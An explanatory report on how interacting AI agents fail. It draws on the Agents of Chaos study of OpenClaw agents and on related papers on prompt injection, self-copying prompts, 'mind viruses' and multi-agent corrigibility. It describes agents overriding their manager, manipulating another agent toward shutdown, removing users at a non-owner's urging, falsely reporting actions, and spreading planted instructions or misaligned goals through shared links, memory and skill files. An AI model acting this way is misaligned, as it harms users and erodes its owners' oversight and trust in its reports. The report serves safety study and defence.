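# Failure modes of interacting AI agents: knowledge transfer, circular reinforcement, impersonation and diffused responsibility

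## What agents are, how they communicate, and when a failure belongs to the group

An AI agent is a language model with tools and memory that takes actions over many steps towards a goal. For example, a chatbot can explain how to clear a full mailbox, but an agent with access to the mailbox can delete the messages itself. People and companies run agents that send email, execute code and post in chat rooms. Increasingly, these agents exchange messages, edit the same files and act on each other's output, so a weakness in one agent can cause several to fail.

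Four failures can arise this way. In knowledge transfer, one agent adopts another's procedure, rule, belief or goal, which may be unsafe. In circular reinforcement, agents grow more confident or continue an activity because of each other's output, without new outside evidence. Agents can also get identities wrong, either by mistaking which messages and roles are theirs (identity confusion) or because a person or agent poses as another to gain trust (impersonation). In diffused responsibility, many parties contributed to a harm, and none clearly prevented it, caused it alone or answers for it. The exchanges behind these failures are mostly useful. Agents share dangerous shortcuts the same way they share tips on how to download a paper, and closing the channel stops both.

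### From a language model to an agent

An agent consists of a base model, which is a trained language model that takes in text and produces text, and the software around it. The model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and it keeps nothing from a conversation unless a program puts the text into the window again. When the model requests a tool action, such as running a command or opening a web page, the software carries it out and adds the result to the context, and the model continues from there.

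*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with OpenClaw, an open-source framework in which an agent's parts are simple. A handful of text files hold the agent's persona, its operating instructions, notes on its tools and a profile of its user, and OpenClaw inserts them into the context on every turn. The agent's persistent memory consists of more files, which hold long-term notes and daily logs, and a tool for searching them. The agent can rewrite all of these files, including its own instructions, so a sentence added to them can continue to influence the agent in later sessions.

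An agent can act without anyone writing to it first. By default, OpenClaw starts a turn every thirty minutes and prompts the agent to work through a checklist (a "heartbeat"). Scheduled tasks can also start at fixed times.

The owner's instructions, a stranger's email, a web page, the agent's own notes and messages from other agents all reach the model as text in one context window. This makes the agent vulnerable to prompt injection, in which someone places text in what an agent reads and the agent treats it as an instruction. Shapira and colleagues call prompt injection a structural feature of such systems rather than a fixable bug, because the model has no reliable way to tell instructions from data. Many injections still fail, and one agent in their study refused more than a dozen variants. But it did so by judging the content of the text, which doesn't guarantee that it will refuse the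 next one.

The distinction between instruction and data matters because some people have authority over an agent and others have none. The owner is the person or organisation that sets up the agent and may change or revoke its permissions. A non-owner is anyone else who can send it messages. The provider supplies the base model and shapes the agent's conduct through training, while the owner shapes it through instruction files and permissions. OpenClaw gives the agent a written statement of who its owner is, but the model cannot verify this, and Shapira and colleagues found that their agents tended to satisfy "whoever is speaking most urgently, recently, or coercively". The interests of honest parties can also conflict. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a developer, a deploying organisation, an operator and an end user may all have a claim on one agent, and that engineering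 alone will not settle whose interests come first, because that is partly a question of governance.

### Channels between agents

In one common arrangement, an agent called an orchestrator divides a job among other agents, called subagents. In other settings no agent is in charge, and the agents communicate through a shared channel, such as a chat room, forum, repository or file that several of them read and write. Agents sometimes create a channel that nobody planned. Anderson writes in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an essay for the Cooperative AI Foundation, that OpenAI agents turned file names inside a package manager into a hidden message board during the July 2026 attack on the company Hugging Face.

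Whatever the channel, a message from another agent enters the context as more text. A tested fix and an instruction that an attacker planted can look exactly alike.

### When a failure belongs to the interaction

An agent can fail in a group without the group causing the failure. An agent that gives its owner's email to a stranger has failed by itself, however many other agents share the server. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) separates the two kinds of failure by excluding any risk that could arise in essentially the same way with a single system. In practice, a failure belongs to the group if each agent's conduct looks tolerable on its own, or if the failure cannot occur with only one agent.

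Agents that each behave acceptably can still fail as a group, even when nobody intends harm. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5, now an old model, to yield to emergency vehicles by moving right, as in the United States, and another to move left, as in India. Either rule works if everyone follows it. Together, the two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training. A hacking group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 exploited this kind of failure deliberately. Anderson recounts that the group had Anthropic's model Claude break a cyber-espionage campaign into harmless-looking subtasks and passed these to subagents. Anthropic's monitoring failed because the harm came from the subtasks in combination.

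Other failures, such as two agents confirming each other's mistake, need a second agent or at least a channel built for one. Impersonation is harder to classify. A stranger who uses the owner's name to fool a lone agent exploits a weakness of that agent. Impersonation becomes a failure of the group when the deceiver is also an agent, or when the deceived agent passes the false claim of authority to other agents.

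### Safe members, unsafe group

If every agent in a group has passed its safety tests, one would like to conclude that the group is safe. Anderson argues that this inference often fails, and for one property there is a proof. The property is corrigibility, an agent's readiness to let authorised people correct it or shut it down. (It differs from mere obedience: a corrigible agent defers to legitimate principals, as *Trustworthy Agentic AI* puts the distinction, whereas a submissive one follows anybody.)

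The proof builds on the single-agent model in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017). The agent can act at once, wait for a human's approval, or switch itself off. Acting yields the same utility *u* for the agent and the human, and switching off yields 0. The human knows *u*, but the agent is unsure of it. If the human never errs, waiting yields *u* when *u* is positive and 0 otherwise. Waiting is therefore never worse on average than acting or switching off, which gives an uncertain agent a reason to defer.

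Human error weakens an agent's reason to wait for human approval. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) assumes that the human approves with probability e^(*u*/β) / (e^(*u*/β) + 1), where a larger β means a more erratic human. It proves that if the agent's belief about *u* is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the agent is corrigible exactly when |μ| ≤ σ²/2β. The agent therefore stops waiting for approval if it is sure enough of its own estimate or doubtful enough of the human.

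In their two-agent example, each agent controls one advertising campaign and a single manager oversees both. An agent acts by launching its campaign without consulting the manager. If both campaigns run, the firm splits its budget between them and the joint utility is 0.4*u*₁ + 0.6*u*₂. Each agent expects +0.48 from its own campaign and −0.48 from the other. With σ = 1 and β = 1, the threshold is 0.5. Each agent is therefore corrigible when the other is off, because it expects 0.49 from waiting and 0.48 from launching. The table gives the expected payoffs, with agent 1's estimate before agent 2's.

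| | Agent 2 acts | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 is off |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 acts** | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| **Agent 1 waits** | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| **Agent 1 is off** | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If both agents are waiting, agent 1 can raise its payoff from 0.39 to 0.41 by launching, because a launch rules out the outcome it expects to be harmful, in which the manager runs only the other campaign. Once agent 1 launches, agent 2 expects 0.03 from waiting and 0.10 from launching, so it launches too. Neither can then gain by changing course alone, so both launching is a Nash equilibrium, and the only one in which the agents do not randomise. Both agents have overridden the manager, and each expects a lower payoff than if both had waited.

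The agents in this example have the same goals, since every outcome gives both of them the same payoff. They differ only in what they believe about the payoffs. They have no way to communicate in the model, so they are not conspiring.

If the joint utility is the sum *u*₁ + *u*₂, the other agent's contribution cancels out of every comparison, and individually corrigible agents form a corrigible group of any size. Agrawal and colleagues show that a small departure from the sum can break this. If a constant 0.15 is added to the joint utility, an agent with a mean of 0.4 behaves as if its mean were 0.55, which is beyond the threshold. Their theorem establishes only that failures exist, though they conclude that failure is the norm, and both examples use agents that were already close to the threshold. With that constant, an agent whose mean is between −0.5 and 0.35 still defers when the other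 acts. How often real agents are close to the threshold is an empirical question, and the paper includes no tests on language models. It also assumes a single simultaneous move and beliefs that never change. Real agents talk, which could help them agree to wait or allow them to mislead each other.

In a simpler example from an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues imagine two nations whose AI systems detect the same cyber threat. If both systems wait for their governments, each side gets 6; if both act, each gets 3; and a system that waits while the other acts gets 2. Both waiting and both acting are stable. Each system's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, so the risk of being second can be enough to lead both to act, even though both would do better by waiting.

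A group can also be safer than its members. *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (2026) describes decision procedures under which at least two agents bear responsibility for every harmful outcome, which protects against a single rogue or faulty agent. Sometimes working as a group makes little difference. In tests by Anthropic that Anderson cites, coordinated swarms found about as many software vulnerabilities as independent agents that processed the same amount of text. Developers have to test the group to know how it will behave, but Anderson found very few multi-agent evaluations in the reports they publish with new models.

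### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

The best-known classification of group failures comes from Hammond and colleagues, who sort them by the agents' objectives and by whether people want the agents to cooperate. In miscoordination, agents with the same objective fail to align their behaviour, as happened with the two driving models. In conflict, agents with different objectives fail to cooperate and miss an outcome that would have been better for some and worse for none. Hammond and colleagues cite a 2024 benchmark in which language models shared fishing grounds, pastures and a pollution budget, and even the best model kept the resource from collapsing only 54% of the time. In collusion, agents cooperate where they should compete or stay independent, as pricing software did in the German petrol market.

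Knowledge transfer, circular reinforcement, identity errors and diffused responsibility fit badly into this scheme. When an agent learns a dangerous procedure from another, helpful agent, the two share a goal and cooperate very well, which is why the procedure spreads. Hammond and colleagues note that some group risks come from agents' incompetence or vulnerability and have little to do with their objectives. They cover these risks in a separate list of seven risk factors. Two of these factors, network effects and multi-agent security, are closely related to the subject of this report. Network effects include the spread of errors and the correlated failures of similar agents. Hammond and colleagues also list diffusion of accountability among the ethical implications.

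The categories can overlap, since agents that collude may also encourage one another. But the four failures can occur without opposed goals or collusion, so giving every agent the same well-meant goal will not remove them.

### The "Agents of Chaos" study

Shapira and colleagues named these four failure modes together in February 2026, in a discussion of how individual failures compound when agents interact. They had set up six OpenClaw agents, each on its own virtual machine with an email account, 20 gigabytes of storage and unrestricted use of the command line. Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn shared one Discord server, and Doug and Mira shared another. Ash and Flux shared an owner, as did Doug and Mira, and Jarvis's owner was fictional.

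The researchers first gave the agents only the names of laboratory members and told them to send those people greetings. Twenty AI researchers then spent two weeks interacting with the agents as they pleased, with no fixed protocol. Some were friendly, and many tried to break something. According to the study's website, also titled *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira et al., 2026), this period ran from 2 to 17 February.

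The paper describes eleven main cases and five further attempts in which the expected failure did not occur. Ten of the main cases are failures, one of them from after the two weeks. In the eleventh, Doug successfully taught Mira to download research papers. On the website, Shapira therefore counts ten vulnerabilities and six safety behaviours. One of the six is debatable, because the agents reached the right verdict by circular reasoning.

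Each case is a single event, so the cases can't be used to estimate a failure rate. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge this. They wanted to show that certain vulnerabilities exist, which takes only one counterexample. They did not record every failed attack, and several researchers tried to impersonate an owner before one succeeded. The evidence is also stronger for some of the four failures than for others. The evidence for identity confusion is one episode of about six minutes, and the point about responsibility is an argument without a dedicated experiment. Some details remain unsettled. For example, the paper gives the length of one conversation between Ash and Flux as at least nine days, while the website gives it as about an hour.

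Humans also prompted most of the agents' actions. Scheduled tasks often failed to start, and the agents rarely used their ability to act unprompted, even when told to. The study therefore provides only limited evidence of how agents affect each other without human direction.

Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn ran on Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, while Doug and Mira ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Ash had some of the most spectacular failures and Doug gave the most prudent warning. The two groups also had different owners and faced different attacks, and Ash appears in eight of the sixteen cases, so the study cannot isolate the effect of the model. It also cannot show whether agents more readily trust or copy agents built on the same model, because in the exchanges behind the group failures both agents ran on the same base model.

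## How an unsafe practice passes from one agent to another

In knowledge transfer, one agent can adopt a procedure from another, such as a command that downloads a file. It can also adopt a standing rule, such as refusing file requests from a particular person, which covers situations that have not come up yet. Other transfers involve a factual belief, such as that an account belongs to the agent's owner, or a goal, which the agent then pursues by whatever steps it finds.

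An agent can test a procedure by trying it, and it can compare a belief with any other evidence it has. Rules and goals are much harder to check. No experiment will show an agent that it ought to remove certain people from a chat server, so whether it should accept such a rule depends mostly on who issued it.

### Routes between agents

A direct message enters the receiving agent's context and is gone after the session unless the agent writes it down. A shared file stays in place, so agents can read it repeatedly, and anyone with write access can change it between readings. Persistent memory carries a practice from one session into later ones. Agents of Chaos' *How Three Bots Built Their Inner Lives* (2026), a record of file edits from the study, counts 707 edits to Ash, Doug and Mira's text files over 22 days, 71 of them to the main memory file.

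The fourth route is the skill file, a set of written instructions for one kind of task that an agent loads into its context when needed. People write skill files for reuse, so a practice recorded in one can reach agents that have never exchanged messages with the file's author. The routes can also combine, as when a message links to a shared file and the recipient saves the link in its memory.

Agents can even pick up information that nobody sent them. In a release note, OpenClaw warns people who run several agents on one gateway (the program that connects agents to their messaging channels) to review a default setting. The setting lets agents with the relevant tools read and search each other's conversations, including those of other users, unless the operator sets narrower limits.

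### Exposure, adoption and passing on

Exposure, adoption and transmission are separate events in the spread of an unsafe practice. An agent is exposed when material containing the practice enters its context, which alone does not mean the practice has spread. It adopts the practice when it behaves differently because of the material, for example by running a command or following a rule. It transmits the practice when it gives the material to another agent.

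Adoption is the hardest of the three to establish. An agent's claim to have adopted a practice is weak evidence, because Shapira and colleagues found that their agents frequently reported doing things they had not done and made commitments they could not enforce. Similar behaviour in two agents isn't enough either, since both may run on the same base model or may have received the same request from one person. The best evidence is that the agent's behaviour changed after the exposure, though the change may not outlast the session.

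The three events do not have to occur in order. An agent can pass on a practice it never adopted by forwarding a message whose instructions it ignores. For an attacker who wants to reach many agents, an agent that only forwards the message is as useful as one that also adopts the practice.

### Doug teaches Mira to download papers

The study's clearest example of one agent adopting another's practice is harmless. Doug had learned, with human help, to download papers from the preprint site arXiv, and the researchers prompted it to teach Mira, which ran on a differently configured machine.

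Doug began with a command for curl, a program that fetches files from the web. Mira ran it and received a 1.9-kilobyte file, suspiciously small for a paper. The file was a CAPTCHA, a test that websites use to keep out automated visitors. Mira tried a second tool, got the same CAPTCHA and concluded that arXiv was blocking data-centre addresses. Doug replied that it had downloaded the same paper that day without trouble, perhaps by luck.

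Doug then switched from commands to workarounds, suggesting that Mira try an alternative arXiv address, solve the CAPTCHA in a browser, or ask their owner, Andy, to post the PDF. Mira did not have a browser. Doug described the browser installation on its own machine and posted the configuration script. Mira tried the alternative address, and it worked.

Mira's use of the address meets the test for adoption, because Mira had failed, received the tip and then succeeded by using it. Shapira and colleagues write that the lesson also equipped Mira with a browser for future tasks, but the dialogue they print ends with the successful download, before any installation. On that evidence, Mira was only exposed to the browser set-up. They do not report that Mira taught the method to a third agent.

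The study's website lists this case among the safety behaviours, which seems fair for public research papers. Still, Doug's suggestions included having a bot solve a test meant to keep bots out. The same advice would be unsafe on a site whose operator has good reason to exclude bots, and the conversation could run exactly as it did here. Shapira and colleagues describe the exchange as high in trust and free of defensive behaviour, which would make a harmful lesson quick to teach, as it did this useful one.

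### Doug warns Mira about a researcher

Natalie Shapira separately asked two agents, Doug and Mira, to move a file. Doug refused and Mira complied. Andy then reminded both to check their email, and each posted a summary of its recent activity in a shared channel. Without further prompting, they read and reacted to each other's summaries.

Doug warned Mira that Shapira was following the same pattern with both of them. She had started with a legitimate conversation about research, then asked for directory listings, and then asked them to move files. Doug called this social engineering, which means manipulating someone into giving access or information. Mira asked Andy which of the two agents had the right approach and then, with no reported answer from him, told Doug it would stop complying with Shapira's file requests.

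Here Doug passed on to Mira a belief about a person's intentions and a rule for dealing with that person. Mira had complied before the warning and promised to refuse after it, which suggests that Mira adopted the rule, but the paper reports no test of the promise. The researchers also could not find a lasting entry for the rule in Mira's memory files. The February version of the paper stated that the agents "updated their behavior". The revised web version states only that they attempted to, and its title for the case ends with "(Kindof)". If the rule existed only in the context of that conversation, it would have been lost with that context.

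The two agents ran on the same base model and had the same owner, so neither the model nor the owner explains why they treated the request differently. Mira attributed the difference to having given more weight to the research context. Doug's self-description on Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* mentions a leaning towards scepticism, so the agents' persona files may have contributed. The difference may also have been chance, and a single episode isn't enough to tell.

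Doug was right here, since the researchers call the episode an attack attempt. But Mira had little way to check Doug's judgement of someone's motives, and a mistaken warning could just as easily have turned Mira against an honest colleague. Shapira and colleagues leave open whether agents should have this much influence over each other's policies, and whether an agent should tell its owner, or need the owner's approval, before it changes a policy that matters for safety.

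### The constitution that Ash shared

The harmful case began when Negev, a researcher with no authority over Ash, proposed that the two of them write a "constitution", a set of rules for managing the Discord server. They kept the text in a Gist, a small document hosted on GitHub, and Negev could still edit it. Ash saved a link to the Gist in its memory file.

Negev then added "holidays" to the constitution, days on which agents should behave in a particular way. On one, Ash was supposed to manipulate other agents into shutting down. On another, it had to address certain users in the style of a pirate or a film trailer. On a third, agents could talk only with humans and humans only with agents, and Ash could send professional emails on request without permission. Shapira and colleagues think the holiday format aroused less suspicion than plain rules would have, though they report no comparison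 of the two.

When Negev reminded Ash to read the constitution and act accordingly, Ash refused about half the time. Negev then reworded the instruction, sometimes using the reasons Ash had given for refusing, and Ash eventually complied in every case. (The February version of the paper describes Ash as complying "readily", which the revised version corrects.) Ash sent Flux six manipulative emails intended to make Flux shut down. Negev also planted a table of "banned members" in the constitution, and when asked to enforce it, Ash removed people from the server, including Shapira.

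Ash adopted the harmful rules from a human, then gave the link to another agent, Jarvis. Shapira and colleagues describe this transfer in two ways that do not quite agree. In their discussion, they write that Ash shared the link unprompted, which brought a second agent within the attacker's reach. In their case report, Ash shared the link and explained the document when other agents asked about the constitution.

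The two accounts are compatible if the other agents asked only what the constitution was and Ash volunteered the link. "Unprompted" would then mean only that nobody had told Ash to distribute the document, which is a weaker claim than the discussion suggests. An agent that shares a document only with those who ask about it reaches fewer agents than it could by sending the document to everyone in its address book. But answering a colleague's question is ordinary helpful behaviour, and it would be much harder to forbid.

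Neither version of the paper describes Jarvis opening the document, saving the link or following any of the rules, and the public record of memory edits covers only Ash, Doug and Mira. The evidence therefore shows that Jarvis was exposed to the link, but not whether it adopted the rules. According to the study's website, a vulnerability in one agent "may propagate automatically to connected agents", which inherit the compromised state. That could happen, but this case doesn't demonstrate it. Even if Jarvis saved the link, it might not have acted on it without a reminder, since Ash acted on the holidays when Negev reminded it to.

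The emails to Flux resulted from the corrupted rules. If Flux had shut down, it would have been harmed by the constitution without ever adopting it.

### The broadcast that Ash refused

According to the log dates, Ash had refused a much more explicit attempt to use it to spread harmful instructions one day earlier. A researcher named Sam asked it to publish a "system broadcast" on Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents. Part of the message was in Base64, an encoding that makes text unreadable at a glance. This part instructed any agent that read it to send its unique identifier to an outside email address and to post a false warning that a server was about to erase everyone's data. Ash decoded the text, identified it as an attempt to extract data and amplify harm, and refused to publish the broadcast.

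Ash was exposed to the instructions but neither adopted them nor passed them on. Shapira and colleagues report that Ash remained consistent across more than 14 variations, but most of the methods they describe did not test whether Ash would pass instructions on. One used an image with written instructions to try to make Ash carry out the scheme itself. Others used fake configuration commands and fake authority tags to try to obtain restricted information, such as how to hot-wire a car. The evidence that Ash refuses to spread malicious messages comes mainly from the one broadcast.

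Ash refused the broadcast but shared the constitution, probably because the two looked very different to it. The broadcast came from someone else, concealed part of its content and asked for something plainly harmful. Ash had helped to write the constitution, kept the link in its own memory and was explaining it to agents it knew. Judging a message by its content also protects an agent only if the harm is there at the time. Negev's edits added and removed the harmful parts of the constitution, so an agent could have read it on a day when it contained nothing worse than pirate jargon.

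### Malicious and faulty skill files

A skill file can spread an unsafe practice especially easily because agents load it in order to follow it. Every line in the file is supposed to be an instruction, so a harmful one doesn't stand out, whereas an instruction hidden in an email has to look like something the agent should obey. Shapira and colleagues cite 2025 work by Schmotz and colleagues showing that skill files make very simple prompt injections possible, and that these can lead an agent to send private data to an outsider. Under the test above, this is evidence that an agent that loads the file can adopt the practice. For the practice to pass between agents, the first agent would also have to write the skill, recommend it or copy it into a shared folder.

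A skill file can also do damage without malice. Suppose Doug had saved its first curl command as a skill called "download a paper". The command worked on Doug's machine, but on Mira's it would have saved a CAPTCHA page under a name ending in ".pdf". Mira noticed the problem because it checked the file size, and it could ask Doug what to do. An agent that took the skill from a folder would have no teacher to ask, and a less careful one would report that it had the paper. A procedure that was reliable for its author can produce false reports elsewhere because the file records the steps but not the conditions under which they work.

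A related attack gives an idea of how widely reusable components can spread. Krebs on Security (2026) describes an attack on the coding assistant Cline that began with a prompt injection and left unwanted copies of OpenClaw, with full system access, on thousands of machines. That attack spread software through the ordinary supply chain, so it is not an example of agents learning from each other. But skill files are distributed in the same way, from one publisher to many users who install what they are given.

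### Why a link is riskier than a copy

If Ash had pasted the text of the constitution into its memory instead of the link, Negev would have had to include the harmful holidays in the version Ash accepted, where Ash could have read them. Any later change would have required another request, which Ash could have refused.

An agent that relies on a linked document can approve one text and later follow another. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. The author can keep the document harmless while people examine it, change it afterwards, and change it back once the damage is done. One edit also reaches every agent that uses the link, including agents the author has never contacted. So Ash's message to Jarvis mattered even if Jarvis did nothing, because the link would lead to whatever Negev wrote next.

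A link also lets the attacker try repeatedly. If Ash refused each new wording independently with probability one half, it would refuse five in a row about 3% of the time. The attempts were not independent, since Negev learned from the refusals, which presumably made Ash less likely to keep refusing. According to the study's website, no amount of model capability will stop an agent from trusting a document that it fetches from an address a user controls. That seems too strong, given that Ash's judgement blocked about half of the requests, but partial resistance is of little use against someone who can keep editing the document.

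Copies also have drawbacks. If Doug had found an error in its download instructions, correcting a linked document would have fixed them for every reader, but old copies would have stayed wrong. Harmful text is also harder to withdraw once agents have copied it, because the copies remain after the host takes the page down. The better choice depends on who can edit the page. A live link is reasonable if only the owner can edit it. If a non-owner can edit it, an agent should keep a copy of the version it has examined or link to that version, which GitHub allows because each Gist keeps its earlier revisions.

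### Accepting the useful lesson and rejecting the harmful one

To learn from Doug and still turn down the constitution, an agent would need to know where the material came from, who can still change it, and whether it suits the agent's own situation.

Origin means the original author, who may not be the agent that sent the message. Jarvis received the link from Ash, a familiar agent on the same server, but a non-owner had shaped the text and still controlled it. A statement of authorship inside the document would not help much, because whoever writes the document can write that too. Information about authorship and editing rights has to come from outside the text, for example from GitHub's record of who owns the Gist. Ash could have found out that Negev could edit the constitution, but this would have protected Ash only if it had also treated each new version as a new request from a non-owner.

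Of these conditions, the agents in the study handled fit best. Mira ran Doug's first command on its own machine, saw that it had failed and worked out why, and then tested the alternative address before relying on it. Trials like these catch faulty procedures but are much worse at catching unsafe ones, which often work. For example, Mira moved the file for Shapira, who had no authority to ask for this. A trial could not have detected that problem, and Mira saw it only after Doug pointed it out.

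This suggests treating the kinds of knowledge differently. An agent can reasonably accept a procedure from another agent if it can read the whole procedure, try it where mistakes do little harm, and see that it gives nobody new access. Rules and goals should come from someone with authority, which another agent normally lacks. Mira was therefore right to ask Andy, although the agent went ahead before any reported answer. An agent that asked its owner about every tip would be nearly useless, so it has to accept some without asking. But some lessons involve both a procedure and a rule. Following Doug's advice on CAPTCHAs, for example, meant using a procedure and also deciding that a website's ban on bots did not apply.

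## How far unsafe practices spread, and what stops them

Ash shared the link to its constitution with one other agent, and there is no evidence that the rules spread further. In a larger network, a practice that passes from one agent to another may reach only a handful of agents or nearly all of them. A simple model from epidemiology shows what determines how far it spreads.

### The spread model

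Suppose each adopter of a practice exposes *k* other agents to it, and each exposed agent adopts it with probability *p*. One adopter then produces *R* = *k* × *p* new adopters on average. If *R* is above 1, each generation of adopters tends to be larger than the last. If *R* is below 1, the generations shrink until the practice dies out.

With *k* = 6 and *p* = 0.3, *R* is 1.8, and the fifth generation after the first agent has about 19 adopters on average. With *p* = 0.15, *R* is 0.9, and the expected total, including the first agent, is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 1/(1 − *R*) = 10 agents.

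These are averages, and single outbreaks vary a lot. If the six agents decide independently, even at *R* = 1.8 there is a 12% chance that none of them adopts the practice, and a 19% chance that it eventually dies out. At *R* = 0.9, about half of outbreaks stop at one or two agents, while a few reach far more than ten.

A defence therefore doesn't have to block every transfer. Halving *p* was enough to turn growth into extinction. But when *R* is close to 1, a small error in it has a large effect on the expected total, which is 10 agents at *R* = 0.9 and 20 at *R* = 0.95. A measured adoption rate is also of little use for predicting spread in a real network without *k*, which must be averaged over all adopters, including those that never mention the practice.

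### What the model leaves out

On a forum, an agent exposes everyone who reads its post, and the post stays up after the agent has moved on. With 1,000 readers, an adoption rate of 0.2% is enough for *R* = 2. The formula does not account for growth slowing as fewer agents are left to adopt the practice.

This model of spread treats agents as interchangeable, but how readily an agent adopts a practice depends on its base model. If half of the agents run on a base model that always refuses and the rest adopt with probability 0.3, the average *p* is 0.15, and the practice dies out at *k* = 6. If all of them run on the susceptible model, there are no refusing agents to slow the spread. An attacker who finds wording that works on one copy can expect it to work on the others.

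How readily an agent adopts a practice can also depend on how many others already have. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) reports that once a committed minority exceeds a critical share of a group, it can persuade agents that behave well when tested alone, and that these agents keep the new position even after the minority withdraws. A practice with *R* below 1 could therefore become established if enough agents introduced it together.

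After its context has been cleared, an agent can readopt an unsafe practice from its own stored notes. *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (2026) uses 20 scenarios to study agents that write misaligned goals into memory that later agents inherit. Every frontier model in the study could pass on such a goal. The goals persisted through 100 unrelated sessions and also passed to more capable and better-aligned successor models. Propagation still occurred in 18% of runs when the first agent had only misaligned values, with no explicit goal or instruction to propagate.

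Finally, agents retell things in their own words, so the practice that reaches the tenth agent may differ from the one the first agent adopted. Some version of a message can then keep spreading, with *R* above 1, while its harmful part disappears.

### Self-copying images and prompts in 2024

An early study, *Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), showed how fast harmful behavior can spread when little stops it. The study simulated up to a million agents, all running on LLaVA-1.5, an early model that reads images as well as text. In each round, the agents chatted in random pairs. One agent picked an image from its album and sent it with a question, and the other answered and saved the image in its own album. The researchers put a single manipulated image into one agent's album. They had designed it so that agents would pick it whatever the topic and produce harmful text when they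 saw it. After 27 to 31 rounds, nearly all of the million agents were producing harmful text.

Gu and colleagues also extended the spread model to cover recovery. If *c* is the share of agents that carry the image, then

d*c*/d*t* = β*c*(1 − *c*)/2 − γ*c*.

Here β is the chance that a carrier passes the image on when it asks the question, and γ is the chance that a carrier loses the image in a given round. The equation divides by two because a carrier asks the question in only half of its rounds, and it includes the factor 1 − *c* because a carrier can infect only agents that don't yet have the image. A carrier keeps the image for 1/γ rounds on average, so *R*, the number of others it infects early in an outbreak, is β/(2γ). Gu and colleagues show that the image dies out if β ≤ 2γ, which means *R* is at most 1. Otherwise the share of carriers settles at 1 − 2γ/β, which is half of the agents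 when *R* = 2.

The time to infect a given share of agents grows only with the logarithm of their number. If every contact succeeds and no agent recovers, infecting a billion agents takes about 14 more rounds than infecting a million. But the software in this simulation saved every image an agent received, so exposure and adoption were almost the same thing.

*Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) tested a self-copying text prompt on agents running GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo. The prompt made an agent drop its task, carry out the attacker's, and repeat the whole prompt in its output for the next agent to read. Lee and Tiwari hid it in emails, PDFs and web pages that the first agent in a chain had to process. When each agent saw only part of the earlier conversation, an instruction that did not copy itself rarely got past the second agent. The self-copying prompt got further, but its success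 rate was about 20% lower than when every agent saw the full history.

Lee and Tiwari also simulated a town of 10 to 50 GPT-4o agents that met in random pairs. Starting from one agent, the prompt reached everyone after 4.7 turns in the town of ten and after about 11 in the town of fifty, little more than twice as long for five times as many agents. To spread this way, the prompt needed an added sentence that manipulated how agents ranked their memories. At each step, an agent recalled only its three highest-ranked memories, and part of the ranking was an importance score from 1 to 10 that a language model assigned. GPT-4o gave the prompt an average score of 1.94 without the added sentence and 10 with it. Without the sentence, the prompt died out after three turns because the agents no longer recalled it.

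Lee and Tiwari found that GPT-4o was better than GPT-3.5 at recognising the attack, yet more dangerous once compromised. GPT-3.5 often did nothing or copied the prompt incompletely. A more capable model can therefore have a lower *p* and still spread the attack more effectively once compromised.

### Persuading current models

In both 2024 studies, the spread depended mostly on automatic copying or hijacked instructions. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) asked whether agents can also persuade each other to pass something on. They define a mind virus as an idea or goal that leads the agents that adopt it to spread it. They had the model Kimi K2.5 write candidate texts, tested how well these spread, and had Kimi rewrite the best ones over several generations.

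In their first setting, six agents worked on a shared programming project for 30 turns each. One of them had the idea in its system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) and could only message the others. The researchers used a fairly strict test for adoption, counting an agent as an adopter only if its memory file clearly advocated the idea at the end.

Harmless ideas, such as concern for whales, spread more readily than harmful ones. The idea that AI systems should dominate humans spread among agents running on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. The Gemini agents stopped working on their tasks and wrote scripts to keep the idea in place, though truly harmful actions were rare. In one trial out of 20, an agent sent a command to the cloud service that hosted the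 machine. Adoption was low for every idea when the first agent could reach only one teammate, because that teammate usually failed to convince the rest.

The second setting tested longer chains. Each agent had a memory file and a persona file called SOUL.md, modelled on OpenClaw's. The software inserted SOUL.md into the agent's system prompt at the start of every session. The researchers developed four texts that asked for an action. The mildest asked the agent to save an advertisement for a cryptocurrency, and the worst asked it to delete a user's files or run an installation script from an unknown source. Two agents exchanged messages for ten turns each and then lost their context, so only their files survived. Agents that had adopted a text then met new ones. All four texts spread on Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and after a small drop at the second hop, the rate of spread hardly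 fell.

Agents that stored the text in SOUL.md infected the next agent in 55% of attempts, compared with 17% for agents that stored it in another file. Under the spread model, a practice stored in SOUL.md can grow if each adopter meets two other agents, while one stored elsewhere needs six. Most of the gap arose because agents with the text in another file were less likely to pass it on. They failed to do so 68% of the time, compared with 23% for agents with the text in SOUL.md. When agents did pass it on, the next agent accepted it about 55% of the time if the text was stored in another file and about 71% of the time if it was in SOUL.md.

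Ideas tended to change as they passed from agent to agent. After several transfers, a call for AI rights had turned into a practice of remembering other agents, and a text about American dominance had become a remark about the Linux system on which the agents ran. The weaker versions spread just as well as the originals. Texts that included an instruction to copy them word for word kept their content best.

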